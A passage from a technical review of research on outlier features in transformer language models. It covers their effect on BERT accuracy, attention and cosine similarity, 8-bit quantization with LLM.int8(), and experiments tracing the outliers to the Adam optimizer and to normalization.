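Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment with five fine-tuning runs and found a similar drop in MNLI accuracy, from 84.5% to 58.4%. They also tightened the criterion, counting a coordinate as an outlier only if its LayerNorm parameters were unusually large across the layers and removing it reduced MNLI accuracy at least five times as much as removing an ordinary coordinate. Because this definition includes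 the damage, their outliers are not evidence that large coordinates are important in general.

Researchers ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and, in each layer, correlated the size of coordinates 308 and 381 with how often the token occurs in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates, but it varied between layers. For 381, it peaked in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also did the most damage. For 308, it was strongest in the early layers, but removal hurt word prediction most near the end of the network. If 308 mattered mainly as a record of token frequency, one would expect removal to do the most damage in the early layers.

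Zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 also changed attention in BERT. An attention head gives each token a set of weights, adding up to 1, over the tokens it takes information from. Many of BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence. In a plot where each row shows one token's weights, a token that all the others attend to appears as a vertical stripe. In the example that Puccetti and colleagues plotted, the stripes disappeared from the tenth layer when both dimensions were zeroed. Over 1,500 passages, tokens with larger values in these dimensions also tended to receive more attention, except in the first and last layers.

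Dettmers and colleagues found a related effect in models that predict the next token. When they zeroed the outlier features before the attention blocks, the average largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20%. Removing random coordinates lowered it by at most 0.3%. The outliers therefore seem to help attention heads concentrate on a few tokens, and losing this concentration may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

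To test whether token frequency causes outliers or only correlates with them, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on altered text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence, and removing the model's most important outlier lowered its MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second model's text had about a tenth as many separators, and removing the outlier lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third, they replaced half the occurrences of frequent words with random rare ones, and removing the outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 76.8% to 74.4%.

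The third result supports the frequency explanation, but Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling the text also made the model worse. A worse model may depend less on any coordinate. The second result is harder to explain, because the model with rarer separators suffered more damage. They suggest that this model had only one harmful outlier and relied on it more. They also found two outliers in a vision transformer, which never sees words, so word frequency cannot be the only cause. Other experiments point to the optimizer and normalization.

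### How a few coordinates distort cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their representations. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A coordinate with large values can dominate this sum. Suppose four words have three coordinates each, where the first two reflect meaning and the third reflects something else, such as frequency.

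| Word | Original representation | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 20) | (1, 1, 1) |
| dog | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, −1) |
| car | (−1, −1, 20) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| bus | (−1, −1, 2) | (−1, −1, −1) |

The cosine between "cat" and "dog" is $42/(\sqrt{402}\sqrt{6})\approx0.86$, and between "cat" and "car" it is $398/402\approx0.99$. By this measure, a cat is more like a car than like a dog, because the third coordinate dominates both numerators. It contributes 40 of the 42 in the first, and 400 to the second, from which the other coordinates subtract 2. Standardizing means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The third coordinate has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 9, so 20 becomes 1 and 2 becomes −1. After standardizing, the cosine is 0.33 between "cat" and "dog" and −0.33 between "cat" and "car".

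Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine similarity between token representations, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average. In XLNet's last layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

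A large but constant coordinate raises every cosine without much affecting which pairs look most similar. To test whether the outliers did more than this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the leading coordinates and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The outliers in the late layers of BERT and GPT-2 did determine which tokens looked alike. When they removed one coordinate from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, removing one coordinate left 82% explained, and removing three left 23%. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, removing the top coordinate left 99.8%.

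They then compared cosines with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs, using representations averaged over hundreds of sentences for each word. Earlier studies had found that the last layers of these models agreed poorly with such ratings, which suggested that those layers lost information about word meaning. After standardization, agreement improved in almost every layer of all four models, except the early layers of BERT, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones. The late layers had therefore kept the information, but cosines computed without standardization had barely reflected it. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers also vary widely from token to token.

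The coordinates that dominated the cosine similarity were often unimportant for prediction. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each coordinate in one late layer at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed them. This is consistent with the severe damage in BERT, because Kovaleva and colleagues removed coordinates from every layer and also found little effect in the last one.

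Later models differ widely in how much of the variance lies in a few directions. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas it takes hundreds in Llama-3-8B. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured single coordinates and found that the largest held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across the models tested. Cosine similarity may therefore be badly misleading in some models and fairly safe in others.

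### Larger models and 8-bit arithmetic

Dettmers and colleagues tracked outlier features in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, using their magnitude cutoff of 6 and the accompanying conditions on layers and positions. The table shows seven of these models. The fairseq models come from Meta, and GPT-J comes from the research group EleutherAI. The last column gives the median magnitude of each model's most common outlier.

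| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
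| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Removing the outlier features raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

Dettmers and colleagues describe a "phase shift" between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, where outliers suddenly reach every layer. But the models on either side of this jump were trained by different developers using different software, and the study has no fairseq model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Differences other than size could therefore have contributed to the jump. The spread of outliers looked gradual when plotted against perplexity instead of size, which Dettmers and colleagues took to mean that size is only one of several factors.

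In 8-bit arithmetic, one large value reduces the precision of every number that shares its scaling factor. Giving each token its own factor keeps an extreme value in one token from affecting the others, but it does not solve the problem for outlier features, because nearly every token has a large value in the same coordinate. Suppose a token's representation contains 60, 1 and 0.2. The scaling factor is 127/60, or about 2.1, so 1 becomes 2, and 0.2, like any value smaller than about 0.24, becomes 0. Giving each coordinate its own factor does not work either, because matrix multiplication adds the coordinates together, and no single division afterwards could undo the different factors.

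The method that Dettmers and colleagues call LLM.int8() makes use of the same sum. If $O$ is the set of coordinates that contain outliers, the product of the representations $X$ and a weight matrix $W$ splits into two parts:

$$XW=\sum_{i\in O}X_{:,i}W_{i,:}+\sum_{i\notin O}X_{:,i}W_{i,:}.$$

The method computes the first part in 16 bits and the second in 8 bits, then adds the results. In the example, the 60 goes into the first part. The largest remaining value is 1, so the scaling factor rises to 127, and 0.2 becomes 25 instead of 0.

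With 8-bit quantization that used separate scaling factors for each token and each column of weights, the 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 16.48, worse than the 14.13 of the 6.7-billion-parameter model in the same format. LLM.int8(), which splits off the outlier dimensions and multiplies them in 16-bit precision, lowered the larger model's perplexity to 12.45, the same as with 32-bit numbers. More than 99.9% of the values still go through 8-bit multiplication, so the method needs about half the memory of 16-bit storage. On OPT models of up to 175 billion parameters, it matched 16-bit accuracy on four language tasks, while the 8-bit method without the split fell to chance level.

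### What the coordinates encode

None of this shows whether the values in an outlier coordinate give the model any information about a particular sentence. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers each. They then predicted the answer using only the coordinate with the highest variance across sentences, choosing one answer if its value was above a threshold and the other if it wasn't. They used the training data to set the threshold and to decide which answer values above it should predict.

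For GPT-2 on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, this rule scored 91.7%, compared with 91.8% for the full model. Averaged over the five tasks, it scored 79.7% against 81.9%. It did much worse in BERT, with 69.4% against 83.6%, and in RoBERTa, with 71.2% against 88.2%. But on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance in BERT came within 0.6% of the full model's accuracy.

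These results concern models after fine-tuning, which trains models to make the answer easy to read off. GPT-2 had the same top three outliers before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have made coordinates that were already large encode the answer. Several other coordinates also predicted the answer well. Even if a simple rule can predict the answer from one coordinate, the model's own classifier may not rely on it. Rudman and colleagues do show that an outlier can carry information about the input, and that a finding about BERT may not hold for GPT-2.

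Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found a more specific role for outliers in the last layer. They called a coordinate an outlier if its magnitude was in the layer's top 1% on at least half the inputs. Pythia-12b had 36 such coordinates out of 5,120. Removing them lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only those 36 coordinates, the model predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the", and was right 4.7% of the time. When they kept 36 random coordinates instead, accuracy was below 0.1%.

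A language model scores each candidate token by multiplying the last representation, coordinate by coordinate, with a vector for that token and adding up the products, so we can calculate how much the outliers add to each score. They act like a nearly constant bonus for common tokens. In Pythia-12b, they added about 5 to the score of "the" both where the model predicted "the" and where it predicted "States". The other coordinates outweigh this bonus when the context favors a different word, as they did by raising the score of "States".

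Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In the OPT model with 13 billion parameters, the outliers' contributions nearly cancelled out, and removing the outliers lowered accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%.

Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, where removing the outliers made the model predict common tokens more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies used different types of model and different criteria for outliers. The method of removal also differed. Puccetti and colleagues disabled coordinates in all layers, which may have damaged BERT's use of context so badly that common words became its best guess.

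### From damage to function

Zeroing a coordinate can reduce performance even if no information is lost, because later layers may have adapted to a constant value there, as they would to a bias. Zeroing also changes the other coordinates through normalization. For example, if a representation of width 768 has one value of 20 and the rest are around 1, zeroing the 20 lowers the root mean square from about 1.23 to about 1, so the next normalization leaves the other values about 23% larger than they would otherwise be. If the coordinate is zeroed at every layer, this disturbance recurs throughout the network.

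The other fine-tuning experiment by Kovaleva and colleagues suggests that much of the damage in BERT occurs because the remaining weights have adapted to the outliers. Zeroing the two coordinates before fine-tuning lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points across the tasks, compared with 8.6 to 44.1 points when they were zeroed afterward. Once the remaining weights had a chance to adjust, the model could do nearly as well without the outliers. This is weak evidence that the coordinates held no information, because fine-tuning may have moved it elsewhere. Kovaleva and colleagues had expected a recovery anyway, since even a BERT with random initial weights can learn these tasks fairly well.

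The experiments on BERT, GPT-2 and OPT removed dimensions by setting them to zero, whereas Sun and colleagues replaced values in Llama 2 with their average. Zeroing shows that many of these models depend on a few dimensions, but not how much of the damage comes from lost information.

A coordinate can be useful without being informative. The last-layer outliers in Pythia-12b improve predictions by favoring common words by about the same amount in every context. Removing them cannot disrupt later layers, because there are none. When removing outliers from a middle layer of BERT reduces performance, the drop could come from lost frequency information, from attention heads that no longer find the separator tokens, or from the change in scale.

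## A transformer trained in rotated coordinates

Zeroing outlier coordinates shows how much a model depends on them, but it doesn't explain why the large values appear in individual coordinates when a transformer would work equally well with a rotated residual stream. To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues changed one part of a transformer at a time and checked whether the outliers remained.

They started from the 200-million-parameter model with width 1,280, whose high kurtosis had disappeared under a random rotation. Dettmers and colleagues had found outliers only inconsistently in models this small, but this model had enough of them for experiments, and their number grew with depth. The blog post *Residual Streams* repeated the rotation test on public GPT-2 and RoBERTa models and found the same pattern, so it is not unique to Anthropic's model.

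### LayerNorm

LayerNorm is the only operation in a standard transformer's forward pass that acts on the residual stream and depends noticeably on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single learned scale and so works the same in any rotated basis. The modified model performed as well as the original. Its representations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm did not cause the heavy tails.

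Two later studies also found outliers in models without a separate learned scale for each coordinate. He and colleagues compared several types of normalization and found large outliers with all of them. The version with no learned parameters had the highest kurtosis, which is evidence against the earlier idea that outliers come from extreme values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Kaul and colleagues found that outliers persisted with a single learned scale, but the average kurtosis in their 130-million-parameter model was 140, compared with 230 when each coordinate had its own scale. Separate scales may therefore make outliers larger in some models without being their source.

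These experiments tested only the parts of normalization that treat coordinates differently. Dividing a vector by its size might still encourage large values in some direction, while another part of training turns that direction toward an axis. He et al. suspect that normalization and the optimizer interact in this way, partly because their models without normalization layers had much smaller outliers.

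### Floating-point rounding

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Between 1,024 and 2,048, one common 16-bit format can represent only whole numbers. Suppose a representation contains one feature of size 2,048 and another of size 0.5. If each has its own coordinate, the format stores both exactly, as (2,048, 0.5). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes about (1,448.5, 1,447.8), which the format rounds to (1,449, 1,448). Rotating the vector back gives 0.71 for the smaller feature instead of 0.5, an error of over 40%. A network might therefore learn to keep very large features on their own coordinates.

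If so, rotating a trained model should make it less accurate. Elhage and colleagues took the model with the modified RMSNorm, drew a random rotation, and multiplied it or its inverse into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. In exact arithmetic, this would leave the output unchanged, so any difference in loss must come from rounding. The rotations increased the loss on average, but by a tiny amount compared with the baseline of about 3.02 nats (a perplexity of about 20). Training the same model from a different random start changed the loss much more.

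The trained model could therefore compute accurately without keeping large values on the axes. Rounding could still matter during training, because gradient coordinates can also differ by many orders of magnitude.

### One shared rotation, or a different one each time

To examine training itself, Elhage and colleagues built rotations into new models. They drew the rotation matrices at random before training, kept them fixed, and applied them whenever a block read from the residual stream or wrote to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and every write:

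```
Baseline      stream → block → stream

Shared        stream → rotate by R → block → rotate back → stream

Independent   stream → rotate by A1 → block 1 → rotate by B1 → stream
              stream → rotate by A2 → block 2 → rotate by B2 → stream
```

Each rotation sits next to a weight matrix that training can adjust freely, so all three models can represent the same functions. They differ in whether the stream and the blocks use the same coordinates. In the baseline, coordinate 7 of the stream is also coordinate 7 of what every block reads and writes. With the shared rotation, coordinate 7 is the same direction for every block, but the stream's axes are different. With independent rotations, coordinate 7 is a different direction at every read and every write.

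Both rotated models performed about as well as the baseline. Their losses differed slightly early in training, but the difference was within noise after about a billion tokens. Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis in the residual stream and also just before the first matrix of each feedforward block, after the rotation.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates that feedforward blocks read |
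|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | Similar to the baseline |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

The equal losses show that a transformer can train well without large values on the axes of its residual stream. Elhage and colleagues also took them as moderate evidence against the rounding hypothesis. If the standard axes mattered for precision, a model forced to work in many unrelated sets of axes should have performed worse.

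The shared rotation gives stronger evidence. Let $x$ be the stream as the computer stores it, and let $y=xR$ be what the blocks receive. A block that computes $f$ adds $f(xR)R^{\top}$ to the stream, so the next block receives

$$\left(x+f(xR)R^{\top}\right)R = xR+f(xR) = y+f(y).$$

This is the baseline's update, written in terms of $y$. With exact arithmetic, rotation-invariant normalization and the same starting weights, the two models would learn the same weights and have the same outliers in $y$. The stored stream $x$ would be a rotated copy of $y$, which explains why its kurtosis is 3. Only the rounding differs, because the computer adds up the stream in coordinates where every large value is spread over all 1,280 positions. The outliers appeared on the axes of $y$, where the blocks compute. If rounding in the stream had caused the alignment, they should have appeared on the axes of $x$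 instead.

Elhage and colleagues considered this strong but not conclusive evidence against the rounding hypothesis. One gap is that the experiment can't distinguish an effect of the optimizer from an effect of rounding in the gradients, because the weights and their gradients have the same axes in the shared-rotation model as in the baseline.

The independent rotations show that the blocks need common axes to produce large outliers. Suppose each of 20 blocks adds 3 to coordinate 7. In the baseline, these additions total 60. With independent rotations, each block instead adds a vector of length 3 in a random direction. Their sum has a length of only about 13 and contributes about 0.4 to a typical coordinate, whichever axes we use. Elhage and colleagues inferred from the slight remaining tails that a single layer can produce a small effect, but that most of the effect requires many layers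 using the same coordinates.

The independent-rotation model could have had a few directions with very large projections. Measuring kurtosis would not have revealed them unless they lay close to the axes that Elhage and colleagues checked. The experiment therefore gives a better explanation of why outliers align with coordinates than of why representations contain such large values.

### Adam, by elimination

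Elhage and colleagues had ruled out LayerNorm and thought rounding was an unlikely cause, which left Adam as the strongest axis-dependent operation they knew of. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so the coordinates in which the weights are stored have a special role. This fits the results from both rotated models. With the shared rotation, all blocks store their weights in the same set of coordinates, and the outliers appear there. The outliers almost disappear when the rotations are independent and the blocks have no such set in common.

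Elhage and colleagues argued by elimination, which is reliable only if the list of candidates is complete, and they called their conclusion provisional. They said an unidentified mechanism might also contribute, and they left several follow-up experiments to others. Researchers have since trained transformers with other optimizers to test Adam's role directly. Some later work states the conclusion much more firmly. *S2D* (2026), for example, treats the extreme size of outliers as a preventable artifact of AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

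### Why Adam's update depends on the axes

Let $w$ be a vector of weights, $g$ its gradient, and $\eta$ the learning rate, the fixed multiple that plain gradient descent uses. In rotated coordinates the weights are $wR$ and the gradient is $gR$, so the new weights are

$$wR-\eta\,gR=(w-\eta g)R.$$

In gradient descent on random batches of data, rotating the coordinates and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then rotating. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* and note that it also holds with momentum, which averages past gradients.

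Adam instead divides coordinate $i$ by $\sqrt{v_i}$, which depends on past values of $g_i^2$. After a rotation, coordinate $i$ of the gradient is a mixture of all the old coordinates, and its square is

$$\Big(\sum_k g_kR_{ki}\Big)^2=\sum_k g_k^2R_{ki}^2+\sum_{k\neq l}g_kg_lR_{ki}R_{li}.$$

The cross terms $g_kg_l$ do not appear in any of the old averages, so rotating the old $v$ does not give the new one. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring each coordinate does not commute with rotation. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem, because every square keeps its value and at most changes position. Singh also shows that Adam no longer depends on the axes if all coordinates share a single $v$, since a rotation doesn't change the average squared gradient.

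The effect builds up over many steps. In an example with two weights, the gradient of weight 1 is always 1, while that of weight 2 alternates between 3 and −3. The table gives the long-run averages, ignoring $\epsilon$ and assuming that both running averages cover many steps.

| Coordinate | Average gradient | Root-mean-square gradient | Adam's step, divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
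| Weight 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| First axis after a 45-degree rotation | 0.71 | 2.24 | 0.32 |
| Second axis after a 45-degree rotation | 0.71 | 2.24 | 0.32 |

Rotating the last two steps back to the original axes gives 0.45 for weight 1 and 0 for weight 2. Adam moves in the same direction as before, but at less than half the speed, because the noise from weight 2 now enters both denominators. Gradient descent moves weight 1 by an average of 1 (in the same units) on either set of axes.

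In a transformer, these separate scales are tied to the coordinates of the residual stream. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (Jackson, 2023) writes the gradient of a weight matrix as $X^{\top}G$, where each row of $X$ is one token's input to the matrix and each row of $G$ is the gradient with respect to the corresponding output. Adam averages the square of every entry of this product. In a matrix that writes to the stream, column $j$ contains all the weights that write to coordinate $j$, so the gradient at that coordinate affects the scale of the whole column. In a matrix that reads from the stream, row $j$ contains all the weights that read coordinate $j$, so the values of that coordinate affect the scale of the whole row. If coordinate $j$ begins to differ from the others, Adam's scaling can therefore change in every block at once. This may be why the outliers depended on shared coordinates,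 although the rotation experiments did not measure it.

Jackson also considers two transformers that compute the same function in different coordinates. If gradient descent trains both on the same data in the same order, they give the same outputs at every step, but under Adam they diverge. Singh measured this divergence within attention heads, where the scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so rotating both matrices in the same way leaves the scores unchanged.

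Under Adam, two such equivalent models diverged at the first step. The gap was about 10,000 times as large as the one between two models whose starting weights differed by a perturbation of $10^{-7}$, so rounding is unlikely to explain it. By the end of training, the products of the query and key matrices differed by 56%. With gradient descent, the gap between equivalent models stayed as small as the one the perturbation produced. Singh's experiment shows that Adam's dependence on the axes has a large effect in a real transformer, but it provides no evidence about outlier features.

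The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues trained well, which may seem surprising given that rotation made Adam perform worse in other experiments. Maes and colleagues rotated the gradients of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 before passing them to Adam, then rotated the resulting update back. When they rotated all the parameters together, training took 16% longer, and a small vision transformer's training slowed by 96%. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports much worse results for a GPT-2 of similar size when all its parameters were rotated.

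Those rotations mixed weights from different layers, whereas rotating the residual stream mixes only weights that lead into the same neuron, in the matrices that read from the stream, or out of the same neuron, in the matrices that write to it. Maes and colleagues found no significant harm from mixing weights that lead into the same neuron. Mixing weights that lead out of the same neuron slowed training, though less than rotating all the parameters. They also found that rotating all the parameters made Adam's averages $v$ more similar to one another, as in the two-weight example, which left Adam less able to adapt its step to each weight. The standard axes therefore help Adam, but their alignment with the residual stream apparently accounts for little of the benefit.

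Adam could cause outliers because its updates depend on the axes, but this dependence does not explain why the large values collect in so few coordinates. Jackson points out that with very large batches and a very small learning rate, Adam changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For a single token, such a step changes what a block adds to the residual stream by the same magnitude in every coordinate, rather than by much more in a few. Something must therefore make a few coordinates grow over many steps. Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question in their LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*.

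## Retrained GPT-2 and OPT models: what produces outlier features

Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam as the cause of outliers by ruling out other causes. A more direct test is to train the same transformer with a different optimizer and see whether the outliers disappear. Caples and Neuhaus did this with a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam, whereas it stayed at about 0, as for a Gaussian, with gradient descent plus momentum. The gradient-descent model reached the same loss, although it needed about 16 times as many steps, so poor training does not explain its lack of outliers.

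He and colleagues also found that gradient descent produced smaller outliers than Adam in a small, fully connected image classifier, where the two optimizers converge at similar speeds.

### Five optimizers for one GPT-2

Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on a larger model, a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. All five models in the table used RMSNorm with a single learned scale. They also used a modified softmax, the function that turns an attention head's scores into weights. It adds 1 to the denominator,

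$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i)=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}},$$

so a head can give almost no attention to any token, whereas ordinary softmax weights always add up to 1.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
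| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by $\sqrt{v}$, as Adam does, but does not average the gradient itself. The high kurtosis with RMSProp suggests that the division alone can produce outliers, although the outliers were larger with Adam's gradient averaging.

The gradient-descent models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. The model with momentum reached a better perplexity than the Adam model and had a kurtosis of only 5. The model without momentum performed much worse, so its low kurtosis would be weak evidence on its own.

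Kaul and colleagues also found that, in models with outliers, the largest weights were those that act on the outlier coordinates, such as the weights that write to them. They argue that the optimizer must have given these weights unusually large updates during training.

### How OrthoAdam works

Gradient descent is too slow to replace Adam in practice. Kaul and colleagues therefore designed OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates. Before training, it draws a random rotation $Q$ for each weight matrix, treated as one long vector, and keeps it fixed. Each training step then has five parts:

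1. Compute the gradient $g$ in the usual coordinates.
2. Rotate it to get $\bar g=Qg$.
3. Update the running averages $m$ of $\bar g$ and $v$ of its square.
4. Compute Adam's step, $\bar s=m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, with the usual correction for averages that start at zero.
5. Rotate the step back, $s=Q^{\top}\bar s$, and subtract a multiple of it from the weights.

In ordinary Adam, the weights that write to coordinate 7 have their own scales in every block. In OrthoAdam, each entry of $v$ mixes gradients from a whole matrix, and the mixture differs between matrices, so the optimizer no longer treats coordinate 7 as a unit. This resembles the earlier experiment with independent rotations, but here the rotations exist only inside the optimizer, so the finished model runs as an ordinary transformer.

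In a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together lowered average kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 on the first token and from 352 to 3.0 on the others. Perplexity barely changed, from 13.4 to 13.3. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised the ordinary model's perplexity to 3,578, but the modified model's only to 13.6.

### Where OrthoAdam alone fails

Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary cause of outliers, but their results support this less clearly when the normalization changes. The next table shows kurtosis in the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, using the modified softmax throughout.

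| Normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, one learned scale | 140 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm, a scale for each coordinate | 230 | 381 |
| LayerNorm | 245 | 188 |

RMSNorm with a separate scale for each coordinate gave higher kurtosis under OrthoAdam than under Adam. The scales may explain this. During training, each scale $\gamma_j$ has its own gradient, and changing it rescales coordinate $j$ of the block's input, even though one can fold $\gamma_j$ into the next matrix after training without changing the output. The architecture therefore makes training depend on the coordinate axes even if the optimizer does not. The gradient-descent models in this comparison all used a single scale, so they don't show whether outliers would appear with gradient descent and LayerNorm.

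The softmax matters too. OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 323 with a single scale but the ordinary softmax. Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately in longer training runs, which helps to explain this number. The table gives average kurtosis in two models of 130 million parameters.

| Optimizer and softmax | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2 design, first token | Llama 2 design, other tokens |
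|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Adam, modified | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| OrthoAdam, modified | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, the two changes mostly affected different tokens. OrthoAdam greatly reduced kurtosis on ordinary tokens but left it extreme on the first token, while the modified softmax reduced it only on the first token. The kurtosis of 323 may therefore come largely from the first token. This fits Kaul and colleagues' view that the first token's dominance in attention and the outliers on all tokens are separate phenomena.

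The model with the Llama 2 design does not fit this view. In that model, OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect on either kind of token, and kurtosis on ordinary tokens fell only when both changes were present. The optimizer clearly matters in both designs, but in the Llama 2 design it does not by itself explain even the outliers on ordinary tokens.

### Kurtosis and the similarity between inputs

Adam's dependence on the axes may explain why large values appear in single coordinates, but it doesn't explain why the values are so large. He et al. relate their size to how similar the representations of different inputs are.

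Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs, and $X^{\top}X$ contains the dot product of every pair of coordinates. The sum of squared entries is the same for both matrices. The diagonal of $X^{\top}X$ gives the kurtosis, in He and colleagues' version with a minimum of 1, so

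$$n^2d\,\text{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\neq j}(X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^{\top})_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side is small when the inputs are perpendicular and large when they all point in the same direction. An example with two inputs and two coordinates shows what this does and does not imply.

| Representations of the two inputs | Kurtosis | Kurtosis term | Term for pairs of coordinates | Total |
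|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| (1.41, 0) and (1.41, 0) | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Perpendicular inputs give a total of 8, so the kurtosis cannot exceed 1. Identical inputs give 16, which allows a kurtosis of 2 but does not require it, because the other term can make up the difference. He and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps their argument from being fully rigorous.

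The two cases with identical inputs also differ only by a rotation, which preserves every dot product between inputs. We can therefore infer from the similarity between inputs that they share a large direction, but not whether that direction lies on an axis. Something else must align it with an axis, and Adam is the obvious candidate. He et al. find that the link between similarity and kurtosis depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately, as Adam does.

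With AdamW, outliers were strongly linked to similarity between inputs. In a pre-norm transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the worst outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average correlation between inputs above 0.8. Both peaked at around the same point in training. Scaling down what each block adds to the residual stream made the inputs less similar and also reduced the outliers, so the evidence for the link is not only correlational.

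### A transformer block without normalization

He and colleagues then removed the normalization layers. Simply deleting them makes a transformer hard to train, so their "Outlier Protected" block replaces what they do in three ways:

- It multiplies each block's output by a small factor, roughly 1 divided by the square root of the depth, before adding it to the stream.
- It prevents attention from collapsing onto single tokens, usually by normalizing the queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine the attention scores.
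- Optionally, it rescales the input to the feedforward block's nonlinearity to keep it at a moderate size.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the model without normalization and an ordinary pre-norm model both reached a perplexity of 13.9 on a dataset of books. Kurtosis in the model without normalization peaked at around 20, and in some layers and at some points in training it was up to 10,000 times lower than in the pre-norm model. He and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter versions of both with AdamW. Kurtosis, averaged across layers, exceeded 600 in the pre-norm version and stayed below 10 in the other, with about the same loss. Limited resources kept these runs to 6 billion tokens, far fewer than is normal for models of that size. In a longer run, with 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, kurtosis was still at least ten times lower without normalization.

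This is consistent with the finding that outliers persist with any type of normalization, because every type divides by size, and the Outlier Protected block removes that division from the blocks' inputs.

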